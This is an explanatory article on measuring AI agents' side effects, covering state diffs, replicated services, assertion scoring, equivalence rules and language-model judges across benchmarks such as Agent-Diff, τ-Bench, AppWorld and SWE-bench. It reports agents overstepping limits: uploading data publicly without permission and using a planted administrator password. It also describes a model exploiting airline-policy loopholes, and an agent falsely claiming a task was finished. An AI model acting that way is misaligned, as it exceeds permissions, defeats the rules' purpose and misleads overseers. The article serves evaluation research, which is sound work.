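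### Where the recording stops

No recorder can follow every consequence of a run, so the team has to decide what counts as an effect, and that choice can change the results considerably. In Kaya and colleagues' experiment, 392 runs with default settings permanently destroyed protected data, but 215 of these destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table. On MySQL, 15% of runs caused permanent loss if losing the backup counts and 7% if it doesn't.

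Temporary files and caches raise the same problem on a smaller scale. A coding agent that installs a package or runs a test suite can create thousands of files that nobody cares about. AgentSpy avoids some of this by recording only after it has prepared the environment and before it collects the results. For files that the agent creates during the run, it is safer to record everything and filter later, because a team can change a filter but can't recover something it didn't record. Even a temporary file might matter, for example if it contains a copied password.

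Other software may react to an agent's actions. Closing a ticket might trigger a customer survey, and a new order might start a delivery. Services often pass on such events through webhooks, which are automatic messages from one system to another. afterstate collects webhooks in an inbox because a service can send the same one twice, and the recipient may then fulfil an order twice even though snapshots of the service's database show only one. A team that can't record these reactions should at least know which of the agent's actions triggered them.

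Reading can also have consequences, although it changes nothing. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in a database table. Agents with limited permissions saw the password in 106 runs and used it in 24 of them. In the other 82, comparing snapshots would not have revealed the exposure. Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent can't "unread" a secret, so YoloFS asks the user before it opens certain files and records any access it asks about or refuses.

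Data that the agent reads may also leave the company. Bühler and colleagues describe a case that OpenAI disclosed in 2026, in which an agent already had the right data on its own machine but uploaded it to a public website, without permission, to get a link it could cite. A record of outgoing requests would have shown the upload, but a comparison of the local files before and after the run would not.

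Finally, some effects appear only after the run has ended. Li's simulator lets all delayed requests finish before it grades the run. A tester with a real service has to wait, and may not know how long. In one of Li's experiments, the delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, and an hour's wait would have been enough in only 82% of cases.

Kaya and colleagues found that timing affected their count of lost records in ClickHouse, a database for analysing large amounts of data. An agent had changed how long the database keeps old orders, and ClickHouse began deleting them. When the researchers replayed the agent's commands, they counted 65 lost records instead of the original 64, because the deletion was still running. Recording the retention rule helps because the change to it is visible immediately, even if the deletions come later. Timing can also affect whether a loss is permanent, because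 ClickHouse by default lets users restore a deleted table for only eight minutes. A team comparing two runs should use the same delay before the final snapshot of each.

### Inferring the final state from the transcript

Chuang and colleagues at PayPal developed proxy-state evaluation to avoid building a database. In this method, a language model reads the transcript and infers what the database would contain.

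A person writes a scenario with the user's goal, such as adding $100 to a balance, the initial facts and the expected final state. Other language models play the user and the tools. After each tool call, a model called the state tracker reads the run so far and records the current state of the imaginary database. It updates a record only if the tool's reply reports success. At the end, a judge model compares the inferred state and the agent's messages with the scenario.

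Chuang and colleagues asked three people to check 50 of the inferred states, each taken just after a tool call. The majority judged 92% correct, though with such a small sample the true figure could plausibly be from about 81% to 97%. In a separate check of 50 conversations, two experts and the judge model all agreed on whether the agent had completed the goal in 82.7% of cases. This is lower than the agreement of more than 90% that the paper emphasizes, although disagreements between the two experts also lower the 82.7% figure.

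The scores also depend on which models act as judges. An agent based on GPT-5 scored 85.76% for goal completion in the original setup, but 75.78% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The five agents in this test kept the same ranking, so the method may still be useful for choosing between models.

It is less suitable for finding small differences between runs. If 8% of final states were wrong and the errors were independent, about 15% of pairs of runs would contain at least one wrong state. In those pairs, a tester could see a difference where the effects were the same, or miss a real one.

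Even a tracker that read the transcript perfectly would make some errors, because some of the evidence isn't there. Suppose a real payment service charges a customer but its reply gets lost, and the agent tries again and succeeds. The transcript shows one failure and one success. Under the rule that a change counts only if the tool reports success, the tracker records one charge, although the customer has paid twice. The same problem occurs when a tool changes an extra field without reporting it. A tester could find that change by checking a saved database, but not by checking a state inferred from the transcript.

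## Computing and scoring differences in effects

A program can compare snapshots taken before and after a run to produce a state diff, a list of the records that the run added, deleted or modified. Most benchmarks compare this list, or the whole final database, with an answer key. To see how two agent versions differ, a team can compare their state diffs with each other.

### Added, deleted and modified records

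*Agent-Diff* treats each service as a set of database tables. For the messaging service Slack, one table holds users, another holds channels and another holds messages. Each row is a record with a primary key, an identifier that no other record in the table has. If T_before is a table before the run and T_after is the same table afterwards, the state diff has three parts:

Δadd = T_after \ T_before

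Δdel = T_before \ T_after

Δmod = {(x, x′) : x.pk = x′.pk and x ≠ x′}

The backslash means "without", so Δadd contains whatever is in the later snapshot but not the earlier one. In the last line, x is a record from before the run, x′ is a record from after it, and pk is the primary key. A record counts as modified if its key is the same in both snapshots but something else in it has changed.

The formulas, if read literally, count some changes more than once. Suppose an agent changes the title of issue 42 from "Login bug" to "Login fails". The old row is only in the earlier snapshot and the new row is only in the later one, so the formulas count the issue as deleted, added and modified. To count it once, a program should treat a record as added only if its key is missing from the earlier snapshot, and as deleted only if its key is missing from the later one.

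A state diff also merges steps. One Google Calendar task in the benchmark asks the agent to set up a calendar for an astronomy club, give a co-organizer write access, create one event for a meteor shower and another for setting up the telescopes, add a location to the first event, and delete a cancelled event from a different calendar. This takes at least seven calls, but the net result is five changes: a new calendar, a new permission, two new events and one deleted event. The location is part of the new event, whether the agent included it at the start or added it later.

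### Assertions and unexplained changes

*Agent-Diff* grades a diff with assertions, which describe the changes a correct run should make. Each assertion specifies a type of change, a table, conditions on the record's fields and the number of records that should match. *Evaluation DSL*, which documents the small language for writing assertions, gives two examples. One requires exactly one new message containing "hello" in channel 123, and the other requires the status of issue 42 to change to "Done".

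A tester can set exact conditions, such as requiring a field to equal a value, or looser ones, such as requiring it to exceed a number, start with a phrase or match a pattern. Loose conditions allow for different wording, but they can also let mistakes through. For example, a check that a message contains "hello" would accept "Please don't say hello to the client". A new message also has to meet only the conditions in the assertion, so one with the wrong attachment would pass unless the tester had included a condition on attachments. For modified records, a strict setting makes the check fail if any unexpected field changes.

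Assertions alone would miss an agent that does its task and also deletes somebody else's file. *Agent-Diff* therefore adds what it calls a closed-world invariant. Every change in the diff must either match an assertion or involve only fields that the tester has chosen to ignore. Agent-Diff's *AGENTS.md*, a guide for developers, recommends ignoring timestamps and automatically generated fields, since these vary between runs. Any other unexplained change sets the score for the whole task to zero:

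task score = clean × number of satisfied assertions

Here "clean" is 1 if the diff contains no unexplained changes and 0 otherwise. The overall score is the sum of the task scores divided by the total number of assertions, so tasks with more assertions have more weight. A separate pass rate counts only the tasks that are clean and satisfy every assertion.

Suppose the astronomy task has one assertion for each of its five changes. An agent that makes every change except deleting the cancelled event scores 4 out of 5, while an agent that makes all five changes but also deletes a dentist appointment scores 0.

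That is reasonable for deletions and payments, where correct work elsewhere doesn't make up for the damage, but it is harsh on harmless extras. An agent that finishes the task and then posts an unnecessary comment scores the same as one that wipes the calendar, and lower than one that creates the new calendar and then gives up.

The rule also requires the test's author to foresee every legitimate change. If a service automatically creates a second record that the test's assertions don't mention, a correct run will fail. In *Agent-Diff*, the language models Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the assertions, and human reviewers checked that an agent could carry out each task.

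An alternative is to list what the agent must not do. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), which compares several benchmarks, describes ToolSandbox as checking for forbidden events, as well as for milestones during and at the end of a run. Such a list would allow the unnecessary comment, but also any damage nobody had thought to forbid.

### Agent-Diff's results

The benchmark has 224 tasks: 48 for the file storage service Box, 59 for Slack, 57 for the project management tool Linear and 60 for Google Calendar. The shortest solution to each task takes 1 to 24 calls, averaging 5.3. In about two-thirds of the tasks, the agent has to look up identifiers that the user doesn't provide.

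The researchers tested nine models under three conditions. In one, the agent received no documentation for the service. In the others, it received the documentation for the service it was using or for all four services. Each model attempted every task three times in each condition, which makes 2,016 runs per model. A run ended when the agent declared that it was done, or after 40 turns or eight minutes. These are the results without documentation:

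| Model | Overall score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.1 | 76% |
| Devstral-2512 | 86.0 | 74% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 79.2 | 65% |
| Kimi-K2-0905 | 75.4 | 64% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 74.9 | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.8 | 67% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 68.5 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.3 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 38.0 | 29% |

All nine models date from 2025, and most were small or inexpensive even then, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. They are more useful for showing how much results depend on the scoring method. Grok 4.1 Fast has a slightly higher score than Gemini 3 Flash, but Gemini passed 67% of the tasks and Grok only 52%. Grok's score includes credit for partly completed tasks, which don't count toward its pass rate.

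The choice also affects the measured benefit of documentation. When agents were given the documentation for the relevant service, their average pass rate rose by 7.0 percentage points, but their average score rose by only 2.4 points, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that documentation helps agents finish simpler tasks but helps less with long ones.

Small gaps between overall scores deserve some suspicion, because the overall scores don't fit the scores that the paper reports for each service. Every model faced the same assertions, so each overall score should be an average of the four service scores, with the same weights for every model. Qwen3-VL scored 82.0 on Linear and no more than 75.8 on any other service, so its overall score of 79.2 is possible only if Linear accounts for more than half of all assertions. But gpt-oss-120b scored 79.5 on Linear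 and at least 68.4 on every other service, so its overall score of 68.5 is possible only if Linear accounts for almost none of them. At least one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different calculation.

### Replicated services

Outsiders can't copy Slack's or Google's databases, so the researchers built replicas that accept the same requests as the real services and store their data in a PostgreSQL database. The agent writes code that calls the real service, and the test environment redirects the calls to the replica. Each run gets its own copy of the tables, so every run starts from the same records and several can run at once without affecting each other.

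*Agent-Diff* describes a service as a function f that takes a request r and the current state S and produces a new state S′ and a response O. A replica is good enough if it produces the same new state and response as the real service for every request that the tasks use, whatever the starting state. The definition doesn't cover other requests the agent may send.

To test the replicas, the researchers sent identical requests to each real service and its replica and compared the structure of the responses: the names and types of the fields, the way long results were split into pages, and the error codes. They also had another AI agent send faulty requests to the real services, such as requests with missing fields or extreme values. This revealed undocumented errors, which the researchers then reproduced in the replicas.

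These tests fall short of the definition, because two responses can have the same structure but contain different values. A response also doesn't show what the service stored. Suppose deleting a weekly meeting removes the whole series from the real calendar but only one meeting from the replica. Both could return the same success code, and the tests would miss the difference.

The replicas also leave out notifications, because agents can't see them and the researchers consider them irrelevant to grading. A comparison of side effects would therefore miss any emails the real calendar sends to a meeting's guests.

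An inaccurate replica does less damage when a team compares two runs, as long as both agents encounter the same inaccuracy. If only one agent encounters it, the comparison can mislead the team. For example, the candidate might send a request that the replica accepts but the real service would reject.

Roy and Hoelzel (2026) argue in *Copy-on-Write Scoring* that replicas are expensive and tend to drift away from the applications they imitate. Their method tests the agent inside the application itself, using a copy-on-write mechanism in the PostgreSQL database to keep the agent's changes separate from the original data, much as a union file system does for files. It scores each database write as well as the whole session, so a developer can find the step that went wrong. This works for a company testing an agent on its own software, but customers of an application like Slack have no access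 to its database, so they still need a replica.

### Checking the whole database

Sierra's *τ-Bench* simulates customer service. In the original version's 165 tasks, an agent for a shop or an airline talks to a simulated customer and changes orders or bookings. Each task comes with a sequence of correct tool calls. After a run, the benchmark's code hashes the agent's database. It then reloads the original data, makes the correct calls and hashes the result. If the two hashes differ, the agent has failed.

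This method's hash covers every record in the database, so an agent that cancels the right order and also someone else's will fail. *Agent-Diff* claims that the method "checks only the target state" and misses changes to unrelated records, which is wrong for anything in the database. The criticism would apply to a test that looked up only the order in question.

An exact comparison is stricter than *Agent-Diff*'s assertions because it doesn't ignore any fields. It therefore needs an environment in which times and new identifiers don't vary between runs. For instance, the airline agent's instructions always give the current time as 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024. If a service stamped each record with the real time, even two perfect runs would produce different hashes.

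Another drawback is that the result contains little information. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes it as a single yes-or-no check of the final state, which leaves out efficiency and the quality of the conversation. The benchmark can also check the agent's actions and messages, but for most tasks these checks don't count towards the main grade.

The answer key may be wrong. The current version, τ³-bench, includes more than 75 task fixes, some of which correct the expected actions. When a key contains a mistake, an exact comparison rejects every correct run and accepts runs that reproduce the mistake.

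NVIDIA's *About Workplace Assistant* describes a variation in which the grader extracts the tool calls from the agent's output and executes them itself. It does the same with the correct calls, then compares the two resulting states. The grader doesn't need a snapshot from the original run, but the state it reconstructs can differ from the one the agent produced. For example, if a payment service failed during the run but worked during the replay, the reconstructed database would contain a payment that never happened.

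### Tests for collateral damage

AppWorld's simulated apps include shopping, payments, email and music. According to *ProST* (2025), their data fills 101 tables with about 370,000 rows, representing around 100 people. With this much data, an agent can easily change something it shouldn't.

AppWorld gives each task its own tests, which are programs that examine the state after the run, rather than comparing the result with a single correct database. Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark* explains that these tests accept different valid solutions but also check for collateral damage, meaning unexpected changes elsewhere. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy any blue umbrella under $20. An exact comparison would accept only the umbrella in the answer key, whereas a test can accept any umbrella that qualifies and still fail an agent that also empties the user's wish list.

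Writing such tests takes a lot of work. AppWorld has 40,000 lines of test code for 750 tasks, or about 53 lines per task. *Agent-Diff*'s assertions are shorter but less flexible. The operators in *Evaluation DSL* compare fields with values the tester supplies, while a program can also check relationships between records, such as whether four friends' payments add up to the restaurant bill.

AppWorld groups its tasks into 250 scenarios, averaging three tasks each. *AppWorld Challenge*, a leaderboard hosted by Princeton University, reports the share of tasks that an agent completes and the share of scenarios in which it passes every test for every task. The second figure can be much lower. If an agent completes 80% of tasks and its failures are independent, it will complete every task in only about 51% of three-task scenarios.

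### Comparing the diffs of two runs

Grades don't show how two runs differ, and even runs with perfect scores may differ in every field that the assertions leave open.

The state diffs contain this information, and nobody has to write assertions to get them. The instructions for Agent-Diff's software include a command that lists the records a run inserted, updated and deleted. A team can use it to compare a baseline with a candidate:

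1. Create two environments from the same template.
2. Run the baseline in one and the candidate in the other.
3. Compute each run's state diff from the shared starting state.
4. Match each change in the baseline's diff with the corresponding change in the candidate's.
5. List the changes that only one run made, and the fields that differ between matched changes.

*Agent-Diff* describes two runs in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to organize research files in a Box hub, a feature for sharing collections of content. Without documentation, the model tried an older feature called Collections, received empty responses and claimed to have finished. With the documentation in its prompt, it created the hub and added the files. Comparing the two diffs would show a new hub, with its contents, in the second run only.

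Skipping the third step and comparing the two final databases directly would find the records that differ, but not show which run was responsible. If a discount code is in the baseline's database and not in the candidate's, either the baseline created it or the candidate deleted it. A direct comparison also misses changes that both runs made, so two runs that both delete a customer's account would look the same as two runs that both do nothing.

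The fourth step, matching records, is the hardest. Records that existed before the run are easy to match because their primary keys are the same in both environments. But a new record gets its key during the run, so the same refund may have one key in the baseline and another in the candidate.

Unrelated records can also have the same key. If a database numbers its refunds in order and the next number is 500, the baseline's refund to Ana and the candidate's refund to Ben will both be number 500. A program that matched records by key would report a single refund whose customer had changed.

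It is safer to match new records by what they refer to, such as the order a refund is for. If several matches are possible, the program can choose the pairing with the fewest differences. Some records will have no match. If the baseline makes one refund of $50 and the candidate makes two of $25 for the same order, one of the candidate's refunds will be left over. The program should report it, even though the total refunded is the same.

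New identifiers can also appear in other records. For example, an accounting entry and an email to the customer might both include the refund's number. If the program doesn't replace matched identifiers with a common label before it compares the rest, a refund whose number differs between runs will produce a difference in every record that mentions it.

### A refund in two runs

A small constructed example shows the whole procedure. A customer paid $49.99 for order 17 and wants the money back. The order's status is "paid", and the table of refunds is empty. Two runs start from this state:

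- Run A adds refund R-901 to the customer's card at 10:02 and marks the order as refunded.
- Run B adds refund R-377 as store credit at 10:05, includes a note, and marks the order as refunded.

Each state diff contains one modified record, the order, and one added record, the refund. The order has the same key in both runs, so a program can match it immediately. The refunds have different keys. If the program matched them by key, it would report that only run A had made refund R-901 and only run B had made refund R-377, and a reader would have to notice that both were for the same purchase. Matching by order number puts them side by side:

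| Field | Run A | Run B | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 17: status | paid → refunded | paid → refunded | yes |
| Refund: order | 17 | 17 | yes |
| Refund: amount | $49.99 | $49.99 | yes |
| Refund: identifier | R-901 | R-377 | no |
| Refund: time | 10:02 | 10:05 | no |
| Refund: method | card | store credit | no |
| Refund: note | none | "Customer asked for a refund" | no |

There are four raw differences: the identifier, the time, the method and the note.

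Comparing hashes of the two final databases would not show how they differ, because even a tiny change in the data produces a completely different hash. The hashes would be unequal whether the refunds were issued just a minute apart or run B had refunded the wrong customer.

Because each refund gets a new identifier and the current time, almost any two runs of this task would have different hashes. A separate hash for each table would show that the orders match and the refunds differ, but not that the customer got money in one run and store credit in the other. Hashes are most useful when they match, because the program can then skip the detailed comparison.

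Assertions could miss the store credit too. If a tester required only one refund of $49.99 for order 17 and a change of status to "refunded", both runs would pass. Run B would fail if the tester also required the refund to go to the card, but the tester would have to think of that in advance. Comparing the diffs shows the difference in refund method even if nobody expected it.

The diff lists the identifier R-377 as prominently as the store credit, although a customer who expected $49.99 on their card will care about the credit and not the identifier. Separating the two differences requires equivalence rules, and finding out whether run B's agent usually chooses store credit requires repeated runs.

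## Deciding when different effects are equivalent

The two refund runs differ in the refund's identifier, time, method and note. To decide which of these differences matter, a team needs equivalence rules, which state when two different effects count as the same.

### Resolving the refund example

The identifier is incidental because the database generated it and nobody asked for a particular one. R-901 works as well as R-377 as long as every record that mentions the refund has the right number. The time is incidental too, unless something important happened in those three minutes, such as the shop's return period ending.

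Whether a refund and store credit are equivalent depends on the request. This customer wanted the money back and could spend store credit only at the same shop, so the two runs are not equivalent. They would be if the customer had asked for "a refund or a credit, whichever is easier".

If the shop's policy requires a written reason for every refund, run A broke a rule by leaving the note empty. If notes are optional, the difference doesn't matter.

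| Difference | Equivalence rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | New identifiers may differ if all linked records agree | Equivalent |
| Time | Creation times may differ if no deadline falls between them | Equivalent |
| Method | Methods may differ if the request allows both | Different |
| Note | Notes may differ if the policy makes them optional | Depends on the policy |

A team can reuse the first two rules for most of the shop's tasks. The other two need somebody who has read the request and the policy, because the state diffs contain neither.

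The main techniques, roughly from the strictest to the loosest, are exact equality, ignored fields, consistent renaming, unordered comparison, numeric tolerance, behavioural tests and language-model judges. People waste time on unimportant differences if a rule is too strict, and miss faults if it is too loose.

### Exact equality and ignored fields

Under exact equality, two effects match only if every value is the same. Two runs can fail this test even when the agent's behaviour can't have changed. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the code from 71 failed runs on AppWorld, the benchmark with simulated apps, without calling a model. Only 42 of the replays matched the original run's printed output, database changes and grade.

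In 24 of the other 29 replays, the database changes and the grade were the same, but the printed text differed, starting with a login token's expiry time. Four replays had different database records, including different password-reset codes, and one ran out of time.

The simplest remedy is to leave such fields out of the comparison, but this is safe only if they never carry meaning. Suppose two agents each schedule a payment to a supplier, one for the due date and the other for a week later. If the team ignores every field that contains a date, the two runs match, although the second payment will be late. Ignoring specific named fields, such as a record's creation time in the database, is safer than ignoring a whole type of field.

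Even a string of random characters can matter. In one of Liu and Lu's cases, an agent logged in 20 times. They reconstructed this run in two ways, once with the original settings and once with the random number generator reset before every step. Both reconstructions had the same printed output, database changes and grade, but the first produced 20 different login tokens and the second produced the same token at every login.

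Liu and Lu then ran a short program in both reconstructions that logged out with the newest token and tried to add a playlist with the oldest one. This worked in the first reconstruction, but in the second, logging out had cancelled the only token, so the app refused the request. A team that ignored tokens when comparing the reconstructions would have missed this difference and considered them equivalent.

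### Renaming generated identifiers

In the login case, the characters in each token didn't matter, but which tokens were the same did. Consistent renaming keeps this information. The program replaces each generated identifier with a label, such as "token 1" for the first one it encounters and "token 2" for the next different one. The first reconstruction then contains tokens 1 to 20, while the second contains only token 1.

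More formally, let A and B be the effects of two runs. They are equivalent under renaming if there is a one-to-one mapping π from the identifiers created in A to those created in B such that

π(A) = B

Here π(A) means A with every created identifier replaced by its counterpart. In the refund example, π maps R-901 to R-377. Suppose each run also adds an accounting entry that should cite its refund, but the entry in run B cites R-376, which belongs to another customer. No mapping works, because R-901 would have to become both R-377 and R-376. A program that ignored identifiers would miss this error, so renaming identifiers is stricter than ignoring them.

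Renaming should apply only to identifiers the system created during the run. If the program also renamed existing customer numbers, a refund to Ana would match a refund to Ben. It is also risky to rename things the agent named itself, because customers may have to type those names. If one run creates the discount code SUMMER10 and another creates SUMMER01, customers who see an advertisement for SUMMER10 can use the code only after the first run.

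The program can also make the opposite mistake and raise a false alarm. If an email refers to refund R-377 as "refund no. 377", the program may not recognise the identifier, and will then report a difference in wording.

### Order and numeric tolerance

The order of many effects doesn't matter. If an agent has to invite Ana and Ben to a meeting, it can invite either of them first. An unordered comparison checks only which effects occurred, but it has to count duplicates so that two identical charges don't match one.

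*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents in changing environments, compares the changes an agent made with a reference list and ignores anything the agent only read. It requires a particular order only where one action depends on another. However, the agent must use each tool the same number of times as the reference. An agent that creates an event and then adds the location in a second call would fail if the reference did both in one call, even though the calendar would look the same.

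Ignoring order can also hide a difference that somebody cares about. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in the web server Caddy, which failed to start if its configuration listed more than one default address. GPT-5.6-sol's test for the fix ignored the order of the addresses. The project's official tests check the order, so the model's test accepted a fix that the official tests reject. The bug report doesn't mention order, so somebody who had read only the report couldn't have known whether a test should check it.

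Numbers need a tolerance when small differences have no practical meaning. Two values a and b then count as equal if

|a − b| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest difference the team will accept. Anthropic gives an example from CORE-Bench, a benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. Among other problems, the grader had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After engineers fixed the grading and gave the model a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%.

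The right tolerance, ε, depends on the field. A 1% difference may be harmless in a measurement, but ε should be zero for most payments, because a 1% tolerance would treat a refund of $49.50 as equivalent to one of $49.99.

Tolerance also makes it harder to sort runs into groups. With ε = 0.5, a result of 10.0 matches 10.4, and 10.4 matches 10.8, but 10.0 doesn't match 10.8. Whether the three runs form one group or two depends on which pair the program compares first. Rounding every value first avoids this, but it separates some nearly identical values, such as 10.49 and 10.51, which round to 10 and 11.

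### Testing what the agent produced

If the effect is a program, differences in its text matter less than differences in what it does. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) used this idea to check code that agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real Python projects. For each problem, an agent reads a description, called an issue, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs the test files that the human developers changed when they fixed the same problem.

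Wang and colleagues collected 877 patches that had passed, written by three agents. They first ran each project's other tests as well, and 68 patches failed. They then compared every patch with the human one, using their tool PatchDiff:

1. PatchDiff skips patches that are identical to the human one apart from comments. For the rest, it runs the project's tests and records how they reach the changed code.
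2. It picks up to ten functions that the tests call directly, preferring those with the shortest path to the changed code.
3. It gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. The model writes ten versions for each function.
4. If some tests fail with both patches, the model gets up to two chances to repair them.
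5. PatchDiff runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch. It keeps a test that passes all 20 times with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

The last step is fairly lenient. A test that randomly fails 2% of the time, regardless of the patch, would get through it about 44% of the time. Manual checks suggest this rarely caused trouble, but they covered only some of the patches.

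PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches. The developers' full test suite had missed 215 of these. Patches for which PatchDiff found no difference may still behave differently, because it used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and tried only a limited number of functions.

Wang and colleagues then examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand:

- 22 were incorrect. Half of these fixed the problem but broke something else. Six fixed it only for some inputs, three made unrelated changes, and two contained plain programming errors.
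- 4 were correct. In two cases the human patch had made an unrelated change, and in the other two the generated test used an input for which the software has no defined behaviour.
- 51 were uncertain.

One of the incorrect patches was for the mathematics library SymPy. SymPy should raise an error when a point has imaginary coordinates, but with automatic evaluation turned off, it raised the error for ordinary points too. The human developers corrected the check. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so ordinary points worked but SymPy also accepted imaginary ones. PatchDiff exposed this with a test that created an imaginary point and checked for an error.

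One uncertain patch was for the plotting library Matplotlib, which crashed when users tried to save certain figures to a file. The crash was caused by the figure's canvas, the object that draws it on the screen. The agent's patch left the canvas out of the file, so a loaded figure had no canvas. The human patch kept the canvas available after loading. The only request in the issue was to stop the crash, so Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether a loaded figure should have a canvas.

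### What the uncertain patches imply

In the uncertain cases, Wang and colleagues couldn't find out what the developers wanted, even with the issue, both patches, the tests and the rest of the code. More testing would not have helped, because tests only show how two patches differ. As with undefined behaviour in C, the task allowed more than one result. Somebody has to decide what the software should do, and that decision can become a new equivalence rule.

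This happened even though OpenAI had hired 93 developers to remove flawed tasks from the benchmark. The figure of 51 in 77 shows that most of the differences PatchDiff found were not proof of a fault. It can't be used to estimate how many of the benchmark's tasks are vague, because the sample contained only patches that behaved differently from the human patch.

The uncertain cases also have a large effect on the estimated error rate. Wang and colleagues estimated that 11% of all 877 patches were wrong. They extrapolated from the 22 incorrect patches and added the failures that only the developers' tests had caught. The same calculation would give about 31% if every uncertain patch were also wrong. The agents are now outdated, so neither figure describes current ones, but a better agent would face the same gaps in the issues.

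*Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) later audited PatchDiff and 32 other studies. It recommends keeping uncertain judgments as a separate category, and it uses PatchDiff's direct counts instead of the extrapolation. In an older study it reviews, generated tests revealed differences in 16 of 257 patches that people had labelled correct. Ten of those labels turned out to be wrong, and the other six differences were false alarms. People also disagree about correctness. When five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, all five agreed on only 118.

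Stricter tests don't solve this problem, because they can reject valid solutions. Wu and colleagues describe SWE-ABS, a project that added tests to SWE-bench Verified. In 53 of the 500 tasks, new tests required details specific to the human patch, and the researchers had to revise or remove them. Lu and colleagues measured the same problem in tests written by coding agents. GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected 89% of incorrect patches, the highest share of any model, but accepted only 50% of correct ones. Its test for the Caddy bug, for example, required an error message when the list of addresses was empty, which the issue didn't require.

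A team comparing two agent versions could give PatchDiff the baseline's patch in place of the human one. PatchDiff's tests would then show how the two versions' patches behave differently, but the team could not rely on a developer's judgment of correct behavior, so it would probably see even more uncertain cases.

### Language-model judges

Emails, notes and support tickets rarely have the same wording twice, and unlike code, they can't be run to see what they do. A team can instead ask a language model whether two texts mean the same thing. In *Gaia2*, identifiers must match exactly, while a model judges text whose wording can vary. According to *ARE* (2025), which describes the underlying platform, the model receives the user's task along with both texts, so it can consider what the text is for. On 450 runs with known grades, the combined checker was right 98% of the time.

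That result doesn't show how well the judge would do without the exact checks. Two texts can look alike but differ in one important detail, such as the last digit of an account number, so a program should extract and compare names, amounts and dates before a model judges the rest.

A judge can also accept results that it should reject. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models access to the state before and after a task and asked them whether the agent had completed it. In one test, DeepSeek Flash accepted every valid result but also 5% of the failed ones. Checking programs that the same model had written in advance accepted 90% of the valid results and 2% of the failed ones. But with DeepSeek Pro, the judge accepted more of the valid results and fewer of the failed ones than the programs did, so a program isn't always the safer choice.

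Judges also disagree with each other. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model reviewed 150 runs that benchmarks had marked as failures. The two models disagreed on 74 of them, either about the verdict or about what had gone wrong. Anthropic recommends checking a judge against human experts and letting it answer "Unknown" if it lacks information. For run comparisons, "Unknown" corresponds to the uncertain category in the PatchDiff study.

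### When the answer key expects a refusal

An airline task in τ²-bench, the second version of Sierra's customer service benchmark, shows what can go wrong with a single reference outcome. A customer wants to move a flight by two days but has a basic economy ticket, which the airline's policy doesn't allow to be changed. The correct outcome in the answer key is a refusal. Claude Opus 4.5 found that the policy allows basic economy customers to upgrade their cabin and allows flight changes in the higher cabins. It upgraded the ticket and then changed the flights, and the benchmark marked the run as a failure.

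Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls this solution "insightful (and legitimate)". But the system card, which documents the model's tests in more detail, describes the upgrade as a way to reach an outcome that the policy was meant to prevent. It also reports a second loophole, in which the model cancelled the ticket and booked a new one so that it technically hadn't modified anything. When Anthropic reworded the policy to rule out every route to a change, the model stopped using the loopholes.

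Anthropic corrected the airline tasks, including how they handle loopholes, and tested three of its models on both versions:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 appear equally good on the original tasks but are 10 points apart on the corrected ones, where Sonnet 4.5 loses its 7-point lead over Opus 4.1. The corrections also fixed unrelated mistakes, so the loopholes explain only part of the change.

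The upgrade clearly served the customer better than a refusal. Whether it served the airline depends on why the rule exists. If the airline wants customers to pay more for flexible tickets, the upgrade achieves that, because the customer pays the difference. If the airline wants to keep certain passengers on their original flights, the upgrade defeats the rule's purpose.

The system card adds that the model could move the customer back to basic economy after changing the flights. The booking would then look the same as if the agent had broken the policy by changing the flights directly. A team would have to check the effect log or the payments to distinguish the two cases.

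A comparison with a run that refused would show the new cabin, the new flights and the extra payment, and the team would have to decide whether the airline wants this.

### Sets of acceptable end states

Many tasks are better defined by a set of acceptable end states than by a single correct one. The set can be written as a short list of alternatives or as conditions that every acceptable state must meet, as in AppWorld's tests.

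Checks commonly leave out valid alternatives. Of the 150 failed runs that Dong and colleagues reviewed, 16 had in fact reached a valid result, and another seven had failed because the task was broken. In OSWorld, where agents use ordinary desktop software, the checks missed a valid alternative in 8 of 57 runs. In WorkArena, where agents fill in business records and the checks look at particular fields, this happened in none of the 24 runs. Twenty-four runs are too few to rule out a rate of 10%, but it makes sense that tasks with precisely specified records cause fewer problems.

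The answer key may also be wrong. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page describes a cleaned version of the original τ-bench airline tasks that keeps only 26 of the 50. The others had problems such as wrong passenger details, vague instructions, or expected actions that the airline's policy forbids. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) used two language models to find such tasks. A failure counted as the benchmark's fault only if the agent had followed the written policy and reasonably satisfied the user, and a flaw in the task best explained the failure. Where the policy was ambiguous, the agent got the benefit of the doubt.

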